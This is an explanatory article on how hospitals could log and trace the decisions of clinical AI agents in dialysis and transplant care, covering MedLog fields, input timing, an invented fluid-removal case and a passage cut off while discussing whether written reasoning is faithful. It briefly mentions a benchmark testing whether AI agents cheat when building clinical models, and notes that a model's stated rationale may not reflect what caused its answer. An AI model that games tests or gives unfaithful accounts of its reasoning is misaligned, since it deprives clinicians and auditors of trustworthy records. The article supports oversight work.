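# Decision logs and action traceability for auditing clinical AI agents in dialysis and transplant care

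## Clinical AI agents in kidney care and the records hospitals already keep

A clinical AI agent is software that pursues a clinical goal over time by reading patient data, reasoning about them, and proposing or taking actions within limits that people have set. A decision log records each recommendation or action and what led to it. Action traceability is the ability to follow any action back to the decision and system state behind it, and forward to its consequences. Both are meant to let the hospital find out what the agent did and why, possibly months later, if a patient comes to harm or nearly does.

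Auditing clinical AI agents is hard in kidney failure because treatment lasts for years and the effects of a poor decision may not show for several dialysis sessions. Most of the writing on agents in kidney care is conceptual. Measured evidence on the usefulness of decision logs and action traces comes largely from other parts of medicine and from general-purpose AI agents.

### Dialysis and transplantation in brief

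Haemodialysis takes over part of the work of failed kidneys. A machine pumps the patient's blood through a filter that removes waste and surplus water, typically three times a week for about four hours each time. Many patients pass little urine, so they gain water between sessions. Clinicians set a target weight (or "dry weight"), an estimate of what the patient would weigh with no surplus fluid, and the machine removes water to bring the patient down to that weight.

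A patient who arrives at 74.5 kg with a target weight of 72 kg has about 2.5 litres of fluid to lose, or 625 ml an hour over four hours. If someone lowers the target by half a kilogram, the machine has to remove 750 ml an hour, a fifth more. Removing fluid too fast can make blood pressure fall during the session (intradialytic hypotension). Leaving too much behind strains the heart and can cause fluid to build up in the lungs. No single test gives the right target, so staff adjust it over many sessions.

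A transplant replaces the failed kidney. The patient first goes through a long medical evaluation and then, without a living donor, joins a waiting list. DaVita (2026), a large dialysis company, put the American list at roughly 90,000 people in October. After the transplant, the patient takes drugs that keep the immune system from attacking the new kidney. The main one is tacrolimus. Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Machine learning driven precision medicine in tacrolimus dosing* that its safe range is narrow, since too low a blood level is linked to rejection and too high a level often causes severe toxicity. The right dose also varies greatly between patients, so teams measure blood levels repeatedly.

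Surgeons, nephrologists (kidney physicians), pharmacists and nurses share this work, often across institutions. *Beyond generalist AI*, a perspective article on AI models for transplantation, treats outcomes as the joint result of donor, recipient and graft over time, which data from one patient at a single moment cannot capture.

### What makes a system an agent

Suppose a dialysis patient's blood pressure has dropped in three of the last six sessions. A risk score gives only the probability, say 0.7, that it will drop again today. A rule-based alert fires whenever the pressure passes a fixed threshold, regardless of context. A chatbot can explain the usual causes if a nurse asks. An agent with the goal of preventing such drops would detect the pattern without being asked, review recent weights and new blood pressure medicines, draft a proposal to raise the target weight, send it to the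 nephrologist, and check at the next session whether anyone had acted on it.

Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn (2026), in *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, draw the same line, sorting systems by function rather than by underlying algorithm. In their comparison, predictive models and rule-based alerts have no continuity over time, and chatbots have a little. Only agents combine continuity with goals and the ability to act within explicit constraints. A system does not have to carry out treatment to count as an agent. The actions they have in mind are mostly tasks such as drafting documents, suggesting follow-up tests and prompting colleagues, while clinicians make the treatment decisions.

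Their definition includes learning from feedback and outcomes, yet later in the article they expect most clinical systems to change only through supervised update cycles, and they think unrestricted learning during live use is unlikely to suit high-risk decisions. An agent that stays fixed between updates raises the same questions after an accident as one that learns, so learning is better left out of the definition.

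### The proposal for decision logs

In the same review, published in March 2026, Thongprayoon and colleagues propose decision logs that record the inputs, reasoning pathways and constraints that led to each recommendation or action. They also want every action that an agent starts or supports to link to a specific system state and decision point, and institutions to review the agent's performance after clinical events, near misses and unexpected outcomes. Institutions would examine the agent's reasoning, its interactions with clinicians, the timing of its actions and whether it escalated when it should have.

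They ask more of agents than of ordinary models because an agent acts repeatedly inside a workflow. In dialysis and transplant care, they write, "outcomes emerge over time and across teams", so nobody can judge the agent by checking one output against one right answer. They also see a routine use for the logs, which could reveal declining performance before anyone is hurt if read together with clinicians' overrides (the proposals that clinicians rejected or changed).

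The authors assert this need but do not test it. Their article is a narrative review of literature they selected to illustrate key themes, and it contains no new data. They acknowledge that pilot and trial data on such agents are scarce. They did not build a log or compare reviewers with and without one.

The passage on auditing is also short, and it leaves its main terms vague. "System state" might mean only the patient's laboratory values at the time, or it might include the model version, the prompt, the agent's memory and the rules in force. A log of laboratory values alone would not help auditors find a fault introduced by a software update. "Reasoning pathways" is a bigger problem, because a computer can record inputs and constraints exactly at the moment of decision, but the reasoning that a language model writes out is not necessarily what produced its answer.

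Still, the review contains a good argument for logging inputs, in a section on a different subject. Language models can process only a limited amount of text at once, and Thongprayoon and colleagues warn that an agent may miss a contraindication recorded months earlier because the relevant history never reached the model. An investigator would find the contraindication in the chart, but could not tell from the chart alone whether the agent had received it and reasoned badly or had never received it, and the two faults need different repairs.

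### What the existing records leave out

Hospitals and software developers already keep many records, but a hypothetical case helps show why these are not enough. On Monday, an agent proposes lowering a patient's target weight from 72 to 71.5 kg, and the nephrologist approves. On Friday, the patient's blood pressure collapses during dialysis.

| Record | What it would hold | What it would leave open |
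|---|---|---|
| Patient chart | The new target, the nephrologist's signature, the weights and blood pressures at each session | Which data the agent had, and why it proposed 71.5 kg |
| Access log (the health record's automatic list of who opened or changed what, and when) | The agent's account, the records it opened on Monday, the times | What the agent did with those data |
| Model card (a developer's summary of a model's training, intended use, test results and known limits) | How the model performed on average, perhaps in dialysis patients | What happened with this patient on this Monday |
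| Debugging trace (an engineer's step-by-step record of one run) | The prompt, the calls to other software, the results, any errors | Whether the nephrologist hesitated or changed anything, and what happened on Friday |

Clinicians write the chart to treat patients, and it works well for that, but it may not show what an agent did. A signed order can look the same whether the nephrologist thought of it or accepted the agent's draft. A proposal the nephrologist rejected may leave no record, although a safety committee would want to know about a run of rejections. If the laboratory corrects a result on Tuesday, a reader on Friday sees the corrected value first, even though the agent worked from the wrong one.

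The access log has a different purpose, mainly to catch people who open records without a legitimate reason. An investigator could use it to establish that the agent's account opened the medication list at 6:02, but not that the list reached the model, since the surrounding software may fetch a long document and pass on only part of it.

A model card contains even less information about the event. It is the same for every patient and covers only the model, not the hospital's own instructions, dosing protocol or connected systems, any of which could have produced the half-kilogram.

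The debugging trace comes closest to a decision log, and a good trace would supply much of the log's raw material. But engineers keep traces to repair software, so they may record only a sample of runs, delete the traces after a few weeks, or store them with the vendor, where the hospital can't access them. A trace also ends when the run ends, so it misses later consequences, which may appear at the next dialysis session or, after a transplant, months later as a rejection.

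In principle, a hospital could reconstruct much of what happened by joining the four records, provided that a shared identifier linked the trace to the order and the order to the later sessions. Without one, an investigator has to match entries by time of day and assume that no one else changed the prescription that morning. A decision log would mainly add that link and a copy of the inputs as they stood at the time. This reasoning is based on what each record is for, and practice varies. Some hospitals may already label orders that began as AI drafts.

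### Agents in use by December 2026

Dialysis clinics have used AI for years, but few of their tools are agents. In the American Society of Nephrology statement *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence to Improve Kidney Care*, Tangri, Cheungpasitporn and colleagues (2025) describe a certified tool that recommends doses of anaemia drugs to dialysis clinicians, and models predicting hospital admission and death that have been in use for more than a decade. They assume a physician "always being in the loop". They report that AI for matching donor kidneys to recipients had not moved beyond pilots and research.

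Prediction of blood pressure drops is further along. *The evolving field of nephrology*, a report from the European Renal Association's advisory board, describes a prospective deployment of one such system that was associated with meaningfully fewer hypotensive events. This is encouraging, though staff still make the decisions. The wider evidence is weaker. *Artificial intelligence for precision nephrology*, a review of the field, cites a neural network evaluated on 261,647 past sessions. It scored 0.94 under one definition of a blood pressure drop and 0.79 under another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking of risky sessions above safe ones. The review describes haemodialysis research as still mostly retrospective or simulated, and warns against mistaking accurate prediction for clinical deployment.

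Few studies have examined language models in kidney care. *From assistant to collaborator* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 100 AI studies in dialysis and transplantation, found seven that used language models. None of the seven used several agents working together or a system that retrieves documents before answering, and five reported no formal validation. The one prospective trial was a pilot that tested meal plans written by GPT-4 with 35 patients on peritoneal dialysis (which uses the lining of the abdomen as the filter). The search covered work up to June 2025 and excluded conference papers and unpublished reports, so the review could easily have missed a vendor's product or a hospital's own pilot.

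Later work comes closer to treatment decisions, though mostly through simulations, past cases and proposals. Arriola-Montenegro, Thongprayoon and colleagues (2025), in *A deterministic large language model (LLM) framework*, tested a system for dosing anaemia drugs in haemodialysis on 600 simulated scenarios. (Two of its authors, Thongprayoon and Cheungpasitporn, also wrote the review that calls for decision logs.) *Protocol-constrained AI enhances tacrolimus dosing accuracy in kidney transplant care* reports a similar test for tacrolimus, again without real patients. The researchers did not examine how successive dose changes add up over time, where an error in this kind of care would be hardest to trace. UHN Research's *AI for Transplant Decision-Making* describes how a team at Toronto's University Health Network used several language-model agents to simulate a transplant selection committee,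 but for livers and on past cases. DIHI, Duke University's health innovation institute, has proposed AI support for accepting or declining donor kidneys.

Other specialties have moved faster than kidney care. *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the institute is extending a voice agent to all eight of its sites after a pilot cut the share of calls going directly to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds. *Using secure artificial intelligence agents integrated within the electronic medical record* (Rodriguez-Nava, Keyes and colleagues, 2026) evaluated agents at Stanford that judge whether a blood culture was appropriate. The agents had high sensitivity but low specificity. The wording of the prompt also affected the results, so a hospital that did not keep the exact prompt would struggle to explain a judgement later.

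Two systems in transplant care have been applied to real material. In *Scaling Transplant Evaluation Without Sacrificing Oversight*, Chavin, Adilova and colleagues applied AI to more than 10,000 documents from transplant evaluations at Temple University Hospital. The system looks for required facts in outside reports, such as a completed mammogram, and links each finding to its source sentence so that a coordinator can check it without rereading the report. In a sample of 150 documents, it missed 26 of 659 stated facts, or 3.9%. The true miss rate may be slightly higher, because the team accepted answers without review when the AI and a human annotator agreed, so an error that both made would count as correct. The sentence links make the system's findings traceable, but they cover only the reading of documents, and the system makes no clinical decisions.

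The other is a patient-facing assistant called Doctor Xiao Yi, at Zhongnan Hospital in Wuhan. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Analysis of Organ Transplantation-Specific Agent Based on Large Language Model*, studied 1,288 interactions with it between June and December 2025. They do not group the users by organ. Recipients mostly asked about diet and daily life or asked general questions, often at night. Fixed rules send anyone reporting a temperature above 38.5 °C or sudden chest pain to in-person care, and block advice on tacrolimus doses. Zeng and colleagues call the system an agent, but by the stricter definition it is close to a chatbot, because it answers when a patient asks and the paper describes no lasting goal that it pursues for each patient.

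In a survey of 152 users, many said that whether they went to hospital would depend on the assistant's advice (48.0% in the paper's text, 61.2% in its table). The variables the researchers extracted from the logs were the time, the assistant used, the patient's age and sex, and the question. They did not include the answer, the model version, the retrieved source text or whether a safety rule fired. The hospital may well store this information, because the team also describes an automatic pipeline for evaluating the interactions, which would be hard to run without the answers. Neither the Wuhan nor the Temple team has published an audit trail, and as of December 2026 no audit trail from a working agent in dialysis or transplant care appears to be public.

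## What one log entry must record: inputs, versions and system state

In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Rodman and colleagues (2025) proposed MedLog, the most developed template for a log entry in medicine. They modelled it on syslog, the format computers and network devices have long used to send event messages to a central server. They first published the proposal in October 2025 and later expanded it with results from four deployments.

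A MedLog record covers one call to a model, so an agent that calls its model twelve times while preparing a proposal produces twelve records, each with the same nine fields.

### The nine fields of MedLog

| Field | Question | What goes in it |
|---|---|---|
| Header | When did this happen, and as part of which run? | An identifier for the record, the time of the model call, the time the software fetched the inputs, the server, the MedLog version |
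| Model instance | Which model was it, exactly? | Model and version, links to the model card and a description of the training data, any edits made to the model at the time of use |
| User identity | Who or what started the call? | The calling program and, where possible, the chain back to a person |
| Target identity | Whom or what was it about? | A patient number, or an insurance claim for office work |
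| Inputs | What did the model receive? | Prompts, instructions and data fields, or references to files too large to store |
| Internal artifacts | What happened between input and answer? | Retrieved documents, exchanges between agents, uncertainty estimates, memory snapshots, written reasoning |
| Outputs | What did the clinician or patient see? | The recommendation or score, and any explanation on the screen |
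| Outcomes | What happened next? | Whether staff gave the treatment, and how the patient fared |
| User feedback | What did the user make of it? | Ratings and comments |

User identity matters more for an agent than for a chatbot because often nobody typed a request. A scheduled job may have started the agent instead. Noori and colleagues want the record to name that job and, if possible, the people responsible for it.

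Separate fields for artifacts and outputs help a reviewer divide responsibility. Suppose the agent retrieved a note about last week's cramps but left it out of the summary on the nurse's screen, and the nurse approved the proposal without knowing about the cramps. A reviewer could establish this only by comparing the two fields.

MedLog has gaps for logging agents. The identifiers that link several calls into one run are optional, but without them a reviewer can't tell which records belong together. There is also no separate field for rules that other software enforces on the agent, such as a ceiling on fluid removal. A hospital could record the rule's version under inputs, but only if it thought to. Noori and colleagues leave demonstrating agent logging to future work.

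So far, MedLog has run on simpler systems. It produced 223,840 records from 212 intensive care patients in Bern, 3,406 from 15 tetanus patients in Ho Chi Minh City, 3,766 from a language model that helps compile sepsis quality reports in San Diego, and 2,914,264 from a New York model that predicts missed appointments.

The sites also differed in what triggered a record. In Ho Chi Minh City, the software wrote one only when the predicted probability of severe tetanus passed 50%, so the log had no record of a deterioration that the model missed. In San Diego, the software wrote a record for every call, and the system asked the model each question seven times and took the majority answer. Pairs of answers agreed 95.4% of the time on average, but only 86.4% when the model had to identify an infection from free-text notes. Logging only the majority answer would have hidden these disagreements.

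### Building an entry from successive messages

Nobody can fill in all nine fields at once, because the outcome may not be known for weeks. Zitnik Lab's *MedLog API Specification* therefore splits the entry into separate messages. The software sends one message when a run begins, and others when the model produces an internal artifact, when a person sees an output, when an outcome becomes known and when a user gives feedback. The first message contains the header, model, user, target and inputs. Each later message has its own identifier and time, and a reference to the earlier message it adds to. The receiving addresses are write-once, so new information goes into a new message instead of changing an old one.

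The software logs the opening message without waiting for an answer, so the log still has an entry if the vendor's server fails at 07:01, just after the agent has sent its request. If the software waited for an answer before writing anything, the reviewer would find no entry and could not tell a failed run from one that never started. The difference could matter in a dialysis unit, where the nurse may have reused the previous session's settings because no proposal appeared.

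Actions also need to be recorded. Yu (2026), in *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, describes a programming pattern that writes a log entry before an agent acts, another afterwards, and a separate one if the action ends in an error. Suppose the agent sends a new target weight to the health record and the connection drops. An opening entry without a closing one means the change may have reached the chart without the agent getting confirmation, so someone should check the chart. Yu presents the pattern as good engineering and did not test whether it helps investigators.

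An agent can record these details only if logging is switched on. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes Hyperscribe, an agent that turns recordings of consultations into chart updates. It records prompts, responses, timing and model configuration "when audit logging is enabled". In a clinical agent, logging should not depend on an administrator remembering to enable it.

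### What counts as system state

System state is everything that could have affected the decision at the moment the agent made it. There is a simple test of whether a record of it is complete. Imagine that engineers restore every recorded item and run the decision again. If anything except chance could still change the result, something is missing from the record. By that test, the state includes:

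- the patient data then available to the agent, and the part of them that reached the model after any conversion, summarising or cutting
- the model's version and settings, including those that control how much chance enters its answers
- the instructions, including the hospital's own prompt and templates
- whatever the agent had stored in memory from earlier sessions
- the other software it called, such as a calculator or a search index, with versions and results
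- the rules in force, with their thresholds and permissions

A log entry should record the alert threshold, which is easy to forget because it lies outside the model. Suppose a model puts the risk of a blood pressure drop at 0.62. If someone lowered the threshold from 0.7 to 0.6 the day before, the agent now alerts the nurse when it previously would not have, even with the same model, prompt and patient data. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026), a review of automated research pipelines, therefore recommends recording the decision rule and the resulting action along with the exact input, the preprocessing and the model's settings. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to hospital coordination work, such as arranging a nursing home place, and links each action to the versions of the policies that governed it.

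Hospital investigators need much the same list. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) adapts the meetings where clinicians review deaths and complications so that they cover failures involving AI. On its form, investigators record the verified version, release date, system prompt, template, settings and safeguards, and whether the source data were missing, outdated or in conflict. They also record whether being unable to reconstruct the event is itself a weakness in the institution's governance. That seems right, since a hospital that can't establish which version it used for one patient also can't tell how many other patients it used that version for.

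*TumorBoard* (2026) describes a research system in which several agents discuss brain tumour cases, and which records a hash of the model and of the prompt for every run. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and practically any change to the file gives a different string. Comparing hashes therefore quickly shows whether two runs used the same version of the prompt. But nobody can reconstruct the prompt from its hash, so the hospital has to keep the text as well.

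A hospital that calls a vendor's model over the internet usually has no model file to hash. A partial substitute is to log both the model name requested and the name the provider returned, and mark any mismatch. The software for *LeakBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents cheat when they build clinical prediction models, does this. According to its documentation, this does not establish that the model stayed the same. The vendor may have changed something without changing the name, so the hospital would need a contract that forbids this or at least requires notice.

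The log entry must record both the patient data that were available and the data that reached the model. In Thongprayoon and colleagues' example, a contraindication was available but never reached the agent. *MedBeads* (Nakajima, 2026), a design for storing clinical records that AI systems will read, has the retrieval software list what it left out because of length limits or access rules. An investigator could quickly find the missing contraindication if the log entry included that list.

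A lab value can also change in meaning while still looking normal. Noori and colleagues describe a model at Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health provider, that predicts hospital admissions partly from the level of a blood enzyme. In March 2023, Clalit's laboratories switched to a new test kit, and the results gradually drifted away from those in the training data. Input monitoring detected the shift a few months later. In a simulation, the drift would have moved the risk scores of nearly 10% of patients by more than 0.1% after 18 months, and those of about 1% of patients by more than 1%. The harm was probably slight, but a similar drift could affect a more important test. Laboratories measure tacrolimus by several methods that do not give identical results, so the log should record the method next to the level.

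### Three times for every input

A log entry must state when each input was true of the patient, when it entered the patient's record, and when the agent read it. These times matter most clearly for results that take hours to arrive.

Suppose a nurse draws a transplant patient's blood at 08:00, the agent proposes a higher tacrolimus dose at 14:00, and the laboratory reports a dangerously high level at 15:30. The chart files the result under 08:00, the time of the blood draw. A reviewer who sees a high level in the morning and a dose increase in the afternoon will think the agent ignored the result. The entry time, 15:30, shows that the result arrived after the agent proposed the increase.

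Now suppose the laboratory reported the level at 13:30. The agent could have had the result, so the reviewer needs to find out whether it did. If the agent last retrieved laboratory results at 13:00 and was still using them an hour later, the fault lies in how often the software refreshes its data. If it retrieved them at 13:55, it had the high level and proposed the increase anyway, which is far more worrying.

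The three times also give the age of an input, which is the time the agent used it minus the time it was true of the patient. MedLog's header includes the time the software fetched the inputs, but the proposal does not require the other two times for each input, so a hospital that adopts it should add them.

Pissarra and Souza (2026), in *Generated Context versus Governed State*, attach four timestamps to every item of evidence. They distinguish when someone documents an event from when the system receives the document. The two times usually coincide within one hospital, but the distinction is useful for transplant centres because another hospital may write a discharge summary a month after the stay and send it even later. Anyone who files that summary under the date of the stay credits or blames the agent for information it had not yet received.

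### An invented dialysis session

The following case is invented. On Wednesday 14 October a patient arrives for haemodialysis with a target weight of 69.5 kg. The scale reads 71.8 kg, but the nurse types 72.8. At 07:01 the agent reads the chart and receives these values:

| Input | Value received | True of the patient | Entered the record | Read by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival weight | 72.8 kg | 14 Oct, 06:52 | 14 Oct, 06:54 | 14 Oct, 07:01 |
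| Target weight | 69.5 kg | 2 Oct, 10:20 | 2 Oct, 10:31 | 14 Oct, 07:01 |
| Weight after the last session | 69.6 kg | 12 Oct, 11:20 | 12 Oct, 11:22 | 14 Oct, 07:01 |
| Potassium | 5.1 mmol/l | 30 Sep, 07:05 | 30 Sep, 16:40 | 14 Oct, 07:01 |

The agent subtracts the target weight of 69.5 kg from the charted arrival weight of 72.8 kg and proposes removing 3.3 litres over four hours. Clinicians often express the rate per kilogram of body weight. Using the target weight, 3,300 ml divided by 4 hours and 69.5 kg gives about 11.9 ml/kg/h. The nurse approves. Towards the end of the session the patient's blood pressure falls, and the scale afterwards reads 68.5 kg, 1 kg below target. The nurse checks the scale's memory and corrects the arrival weight in the chart to 71.8 kg.

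The complete log entry, in MedLog's nine fields, could look like this:

| Field | Content | Time written |
|---|---|---|
| Header | Event 7F3A, run 2210, inputs fetched at 07:01:04, model called at 07:01:09, MedLog version 1.0 | 07:01 |
| Model instance | Model requested: "renal-4.1"; settings file 6 | 07:01 |
| User identity | Scheduled job "pre-session check", which started when the patient checked in; nurse N-31 responsible | 07:01 |
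| Target identity | Patient 0417 | 07:01 |
| Inputs | Copies of the four values above with their times; planned duration 4 h; full prompt, version 18; fluid rule, version 5 (at most 13 ml/kg/h); nothing cut for length | 07:01 |
| Internal artifacts | Model name returned: "renal-4.1"; calculator result: 3.3 l, 11.9 ml/kg/h; fluid rule passed; memory note of 5 Oct: "usual gain between sessions 2.0–2.4 kg"; written reasoning | 07:02 |
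| Outputs | On the nurse's screen: "Remove 3.3 l over 4 h. Arrival 72.8 kg, target 69.5 kg." | 07:02 |
| Outcomes | Machine removed 3.3 l; blood pressure 86/48 at 10:50; weight after session 68.5 kg | 11:24 |
| User feedback | Nurse N-31 approved without changes | 07:06 |
| | Nurse N-31: "Arrival weight mistyped. Should be 71.8 kg." | 11:40 |

A reviewer who has only the corrected chart cannot see the typing error. The chart shows an arrival weight of 71.8 kg, a target of 69.5 kg and 3.3 litres removed, when the right amount was 2.3 litres, or about 8.3 ml/kg/h. The reviewer would naturally conclude that the agent cannot subtract or was aiming for 68.5 kg, and that the nurse approved an obviously wrong sum. The hospital might then suspend the agent and retrain the nurse to check its arithmetic, but neither measure would prevent another typing error.

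The log entry shows the reviewer that the agent received 72.8 kg, that the subtraction was correct, and that the nurse saw the same figure on the screen. The correction has the same clinical time as the mistake, 06:52, because both are meant to describe the patient at that moment. The reviewer can tell only from the entry and reading times that the right figure came more than four hours after the decision. A sensible fix would be to connect the scale to the health record so that nobody types the weight.

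The agent was still partly at fault. It had Monday's final weight, 69.6 kg, so the typed figure meant a gain of 3.2 kg in two days. It also had a note in memory that this patient usually gains 2.0 to 2.4 kg. A better agent would have requested a second weighing. The reviewer can make this criticism, which is more useful than the one about subtraction, only because the entry includes the other inputs and the memory.

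Some health records keep earlier versions of a corrected value, and a persistent reviewer might find the 72.8 there. The reviewer would still not know which version the agent had read, especially if a nurse had made the correction at 07:01 rather than at 11:40.

### Copies against pointers

The invented entry contains copies of the inputs. It could instead contain pointers, which are the addresses of the values in the health record. A pointer to the arrival weight would have led to 72.8 kg until 11:40 and to 71.8 kg afterward. The log would then repeat the chart's error and help the reviewer no more than the chart does.

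Pointers save space and keep sensitive data in one place, and Noori and colleagues recommend them for large files such as scans. The Bern team used pointers to database cells because this let them add MedLog to a working system with few changes, but it also means their records are only as stable as the database.

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) offers indirect evidence of how much a hospital record changes after the fact. Every day for a year, the researchers ran a model on live data from the University of Michigan's hospital to predict a dangerous gut infection, *Clostridioides difficile*. Across 26,864 hospital stays, the model scored 0.767 (0.5 is chance). It had scored 0.778 on the previous year's data, which was extracted later from a research database. Its probabilities were also less accurate on live data, with an average squared error (Brier score) of 0.189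 against 0.163.

The live year fell during the pandemic, so changes in patients and care could have explained the decline. To separate the causes, the researchers extracted the data for the live year a second time, from the research database. The patients and the model stayed the same, and only the route and timing of the data differed. They concluded that these differences in data access accounted for most of the decline. Entries typically took between a day and a week to reach the research database, and staff may backdate vital signs, so a later extract can include measurements that the live system did not have.

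The overall gap was small and almost negligible for a hospital's average performance. But an investigation is about one patient, and a single changed value can reverse its conclusion.

A log entry can be as brief as a pointer and as permanent as a copy if the record it points to never changes. In Nakajima's design, each piece of clinical information is a fixed object whose name is a hash of its content. A correction is stored as a new object linked to the old one, and the software works out which version is current. A pointer to the 72.8 kg object would therefore always lead to 72.8 kg, even though the nurse's screen would display the corrected 71.8 kg. Nakajima converted the records of 1,135 synthetic patients into about a million such objects, which shows that the design can be built, but it has not yet been shown to help patients or auditors. A hash also proves only that content has not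 changed, so the mistyped weight would still have a valid hash.

Most hospitals' records do not work this way, so for now copying is the safer choice. The inputs to a fluid removal decision are a few dozen numbers and perhaps some pages of text, which cost almost nothing to store. Scans and other large files can stay where they are if the log stores a hash with each pointer, so a reviewer can at least tell when a file has changed.

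The timing of the snapshot also matters, because one taken after the agent proposes something could include a result that arrived while the model was running. Wu and colleagues freeze and hash the inputs before the agent proposes anything, then check the proposal only against that frozen set. They demonstrated the design on past hospital records and have not used it in live care.

### Risk scores that fell as laboratory data aged

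The deployment of BEACON at the Bern hospital provides the best evidence that the age of inputs matters. The system recalculates intensive care patients' risk of circulatory and respiratory failure every five minutes. One of its inputs is lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen.

Noori and colleagues examined 8,718 records from 72 patients, all from the eight hours before the patients' circulation failed, when a good model should have predicted high risk. They grouped the records by how long ago staff had last measured lactate, across a range of 24 hours. The model's average predicted risk fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as the time since the last measurement increased.

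The score probably falls as a lactate test ages because staff order the test more often when they are worried about a patient. A recent test was therefore associated with danger in the training data, and the model seems to have learned to treat the absence of one as a sign of safety. A nurse who sees the score fall may feel reassured even though only the age of the test has changed.

BEACON's developers tested for this problem before deployment. They altered their test data so that measurements came at regular intervals, and found only a minor effect. But the test left out the moments when old data would have done the most harm, which were those with missing lactate or blood pressure readings. The developers had excluded these because they could not clearly label them as failure or no failure.

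The pattern appears when each score is paired with the age of the data behind it, across many patients. The chart alone would not have revealed it, because it has the times of the lactate tests but not a risk score for every five minutes. In a plain list of scores, the decline looks like a patient getting better, and even a reviewer who knew that the patient later deteriorated would see a missed prediction but not its cause. The Bern team calculated the ages afterwards from the times in the database, so a log does not have to store the ages, but it does have to preserve the times. A backdated measurement would misrepresent how old the data were when the model ran.

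The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. The study had few patients, and the groups did not contain the same ones. Patients whom staff rarely tested may also have looked healthier by other measures, which would justify lower scores. Still, a drop from 0.18 to 0.01 just before circulatory failure is a serious fault, whatever the cause.

No comparable study exists in dialysis, where the problem could well be worse. Units commonly take routine blood tests about once a month, so an agent that advises on every session will nearly always use old results, such as the two-week-old potassium result in the invented entry.

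### The argument for a governed patient state

Pissarra and Souza argue that a clinical AI system should maintain a lasting, explicit account of what it treats as true about each patient, which they call a governed state. They think auditors should examine this account because good records of individual decisions are not enough.

Pissarra and Souza contrast a governed state with how a language model normally works. The model receives everything it has about a patient as text for a single call, and whatever picture it forms is lost when the call ends, so nobody can check later what value it had used for the patient's kidney function in March. A governed state would persist between calls and have a version history. Each element would be traceable to its evidence, and rules would determine who may add or correct what. Where the state feeds clinical decisions, Pissarra and Souza also require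 it to express uncertainty, pass fixed checks, and carry corrections through to everything that depended on the old value.

At the centre of their proposal is a distinction between two clocks:

$$b_\tau(x_t) = P(X_t = x \mid E_{\leq \tau}, A_{\leq \tau})$$

Here $x_t$ is the patient's actual condition at clinical time $t$, and $\tau$ is the moment at which someone asks what the system knew. $E_{\leq \tau}$ is all the evidence the system had taken into account by then, and $A_{\leq \tau}$ is all the treatments it knew about. The formula gives the system's belief at $\tau$ about the patient's condition at $t$. In the invented case, the belief at 07:01 about the weight at 06:52 centres on 72.8 kg, while the belief at 11:40 about the same weight centres on 71.8 kg. To judge the agent fairly, an auditor needs the 07:01 belief.

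Pissarra and Souza illustrate their argument with a comparison they constructed but did not run. In 2024, a patient is being considered for a scan that uses iodine-based contrast dye, which can be risky for people with poor kidney function. The patient's last visible creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, was normal enough at 1.1 mg/dl in January 2022. Another institution tested the patient in 2023, but those results never arrived. A language model that searches the chart may find the 1.1 and recommend going ahead. A system with a governed state would report that current kidney function is unknown and that a quick blood test would settle it.

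A log entry should distinguish between a negative test, a test that nobody did, and a result held in a system the agent can't reach. For example, when dialysis patients go on holiday, they have sessions at other clinics. An agent that finds no blood pressure drops recorded for that week may wrongly conclude that none occurred. A log entry that listed only the data the agent found would not expose this mistake.

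Pissarra and Souza's wider argument starts from the premise that, for any conclusion the system reaches about a patient over time, an outside party should be able to reconstruct the evidence available, separate observations from inferences and predictions, and tell whether the system claimed a cause or only an association. They derive four requirements from this. The system needs an unalterable store of evidence that records when the system received each item, and a belief about the patient that is kept separate from that evidence. It also needs an account of how observations come to be made and a causal label on every prediction.

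They acknowledge that their definition of accountability already contains most of the four requirements, so the conclusion follows largely from the definition. They report no experiment and leave open for future work whether a governed state would improve clinical reasoning. Both work for MyndwareMed, which sells a platform built on these ideas. They say the platform's evidence store is in use and its belief component is still in development.

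The case for the evidence store is strong, and the dialysis example supports it directly. There is less reason to keep a separate belief about every patient, because estimating that belief takes another model, which can also be wrong and would need its own audit. Pissarra and Souza accept any arrangement that preserves the same information. For an agent that reads the chart afresh each time, log entries with copied inputs and their three times would preserve much of it.

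The argument is stronger when an agent keeps notes between sessions, because those notes are beliefs. The memory note about a usual gain of 2.0 to 2.4 kg was the agent's inference from earlier weights. Pissarra and Souza would require the note to carry a label marking it as inferred wherever the agent uses it. Without the label, a later version of the agent, or a doctor reading its summary, could mistake the note for a nurse's observation.

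## Written reasoning: what it does and does not show about a decision

The log entry for the invented dialysis session of 14 October lists "written reasoning" among its internal artifacts but does not include the text. Suppose the text read: "The patient is 3.3 kg above target. Blood pressure was stable in recent sessions, so the full amount can come off today. The rate of 11.9 ml/kg/h is below the limit of 13." A reviewer would naturally take this as the agent's reason for proposing to remove 3.3 litres.

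A rationale, or chain of thought, is the reasoning a model writes out before or with its answer. Its faithfulness is how well it reflects what produced the answer. A rationale can be medically correct but unfaithful if something else produced the answer.

### Three meanings of "reasoning pathway"

Thongprayoon and colleagues want decision logs to record "reasoning pathways". The phrase could mean the rationale, the steps the agent visibly took, or the causes of its output.

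| Meaning | On 14 October | Can a log hold it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | The three sentences quoted above | Yes, if the vendor supplies the text |
| Observable steps | The agent read the chart, called the calculator, got 3.3 l and 11.9 ml/kg/h, and passed the fluid rule | Yes, because ordinary software carries out each step and can record it |
| Causes of the output | Perhaps only the mistyped weight, perhaps also the memory note or the wording of the prompt | No, but it can hold the material for testing a guess |

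A log alone can't establish what caused a decision, because that depends on what would have happened otherwise. The entry shows that the model received the memory note about the patient's usual weight gain, but not whether it would have proposed something else without the note. Finding out requires rerunning the decision without the note. Storing the model's internal calculations would not settle the question either, because they consist of billions of numbers and researchers can so far interpret only parts of them.

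A model generates each word based on the text before it, so a written rationale can influence the answer only if it comes before the answer.

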